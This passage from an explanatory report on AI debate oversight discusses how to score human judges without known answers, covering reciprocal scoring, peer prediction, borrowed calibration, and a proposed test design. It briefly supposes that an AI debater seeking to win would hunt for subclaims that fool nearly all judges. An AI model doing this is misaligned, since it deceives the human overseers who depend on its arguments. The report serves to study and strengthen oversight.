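Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a simpler method. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups, and each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and be accurate, each person's best prediction of that median is their own honest estimate of the true answer.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions whose answers would soon be known, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. The table gives median errors relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations.

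| What determined the prize | Error of middle estimate | Error of whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting superforecasters produced middle estimates about as good as predicting outcomes did, and slightly worse ranges. But Lehmann points out that the panel's own prizes depended on the actual outcomes. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when two groups have only each other to predict.

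Under reciprocal scoring, both groups could settle on a low-effort answer, or friends in different groups could coordinate. A judge who alone notices an obscure flaw also has a reason to ignore it, because the other group will probably miss it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each member has an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that everyone misses it is 73% on a debate panel of three but only 0.5% on a team of 50.

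A related approach scores each forecast against the crowd's forecast. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, does this for open questions from forecasting sites until they are resolved, because crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. That reason does not apply to subclaims that will never be settled.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

When a score depends only on the judges' answers, judges who coordinate on a surface feature, such as whether a famous journal published the trial, can score as well as judges who are right. Suppose 70 of 100 trials are sound, and all the judges accept those 70, accept 20 flawed trials because the reports are well written, and reject the other 10. If those 20 trials were sound as well, the same answers would all be correct, but the judges' score would not change.

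Liu and Chen's estimate of the error rates fails here because the judges' mistakes aren't independent. The judges agree about every trial, so the calculation gives 90% of trials as sound and an error rate of zero for every judge. If random checks had shown that only about 70% are sound, the equations would imply that judges accept sound trials 150% of the time. That impossible result would reveal the problem, but it wouldn't identify the 20 flawed trials.

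Judges are likely to share mistakes in a debate, because a debater who wants to win will look for subclaims that fool almost everyone, as Koriat's misleading questions did. Peer scores may still get judges to work harder. In an experiment Lehmann describes, people could do extra, unpaid tasks to get more evidence before answering. Those with a peer-based reward did more of these tasks than people with fixed pay, but fewer than people who were paid for being right.

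### Borrowing calibration from a weaker predictor

Kong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, improve one predictor's probabilities by comparing them with those of a less informative but calibrated one. In their example, the stronger predictor gives half of a set of investments a 10% chance of success and the other half a 70% chance, which implies that 40% of the set will succeed. The weaker predictor gives all of them a 50% chance. If the weaker one is calibrated, half will succeed, so the stronger one's probabilities are too low on average. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to raise them to 20% and 80%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 no matter which investments succeed, as long as half of them do.

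Kong and colleagues tested this on language models. Training a model to follow instructions often makes it more accurate but less calibrated, so the version from before that training can serve as the reference. On a set of common-sense questions, the method reduced the expected calibration error of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.139 to 0.039.

A person has no earlier, calibrated version to use as the reference. A cautious colleague might serve instead, but organisers would need known answers to show that the colleague is calibrated. The method also requires many pairs of reports on the same subclaims, and a person produces far fewer reports than a model.

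A base rate from random checks is a more realistic reference for human judges. If specialists find that 70% of the checked subclaims are true, a hypothetical judge who always reports 70% is calibrated. A real judge whose reports average 80% should then lower them by ten points on average. This adjustment helps only if the estimated base rate is closer to the true rate than the judge's average was. With 50 checked subclaims, the estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points.

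Disagreement between two judges can also prove overconfidence when the true answers are unknown. Suppose each subclaim is either true or false, and the judges give opposite verdicts on 30% of them. One judge is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 15%. If both were 95% confident on average, they were overconfident by an average of at least ten percentage points. Agreement would not show that their confidence was justified, because both could be wrong.

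### A test for human judges of subclaims

A test could combine known answers, random checks and peer prediction, and ask about the truth and about other people's answers separately:

1. Organisers collect 1,000 subclaims that reached the judge in real debates about drug reviews, with only a few from each review.
2. They add 200 test subclaims from debates about older reviews, where later trials or newly released records have settled the answer. The AI debaters must not know the later results.
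3. They divide 24 judges into two groups that have no contact. Three judges from each group assess each subclaim, which makes 300 subclaims per judge.
4. For each subclaim, judges say whether they accept it, how likely it is to be true, and how likely a randomly chosen judge from the other group is to accept it. They don't know which subclaims have known answers.
5. Specialists assess 200 of the 1,000 real subclaims, drawn by lot, and may answer "cannot tell". They also assess the test subclaims without knowing which ones they are, so that organisers can measure the specialists' error rates and use them in Liu and Chen's correction.

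| Part of the test | What organisers compare the reports with | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Test subclaims | Later evidence | The truth, on questions that could be settled |
| Random checks | Specialists' verdicts, corrected for their error rates | The truth, on real subclaims that specialists can assess |
| Peer prediction | Verdicts from the other group | Human answers, on every subclaim |

Vera and Tom, from the first section, would no longer compete for the same score. A careful judge could give both Tom's 70%, which is the right answer to the question about truth, and Vera's 90%, which is the right answer to the question about other people.

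With 200 independent test subclaims, the margin of error on the judges' average overconfidence would be about six percentage points. A test of this size could detect the overconfidence of ten points or more that some of the debate experiments found, but not the 1.6-point bias that removes the honest prover's guarantee in the earlier example.

When specialists can't settle a subclaim, organisers can still compare the two groups' verdicts. If the groups disagree more often than their stated confidence allows, at least one of them is overconfident. For subclaims about what matters to patients, only the peer question provides a score, and the other group should consist of patients because it is their answers that count.
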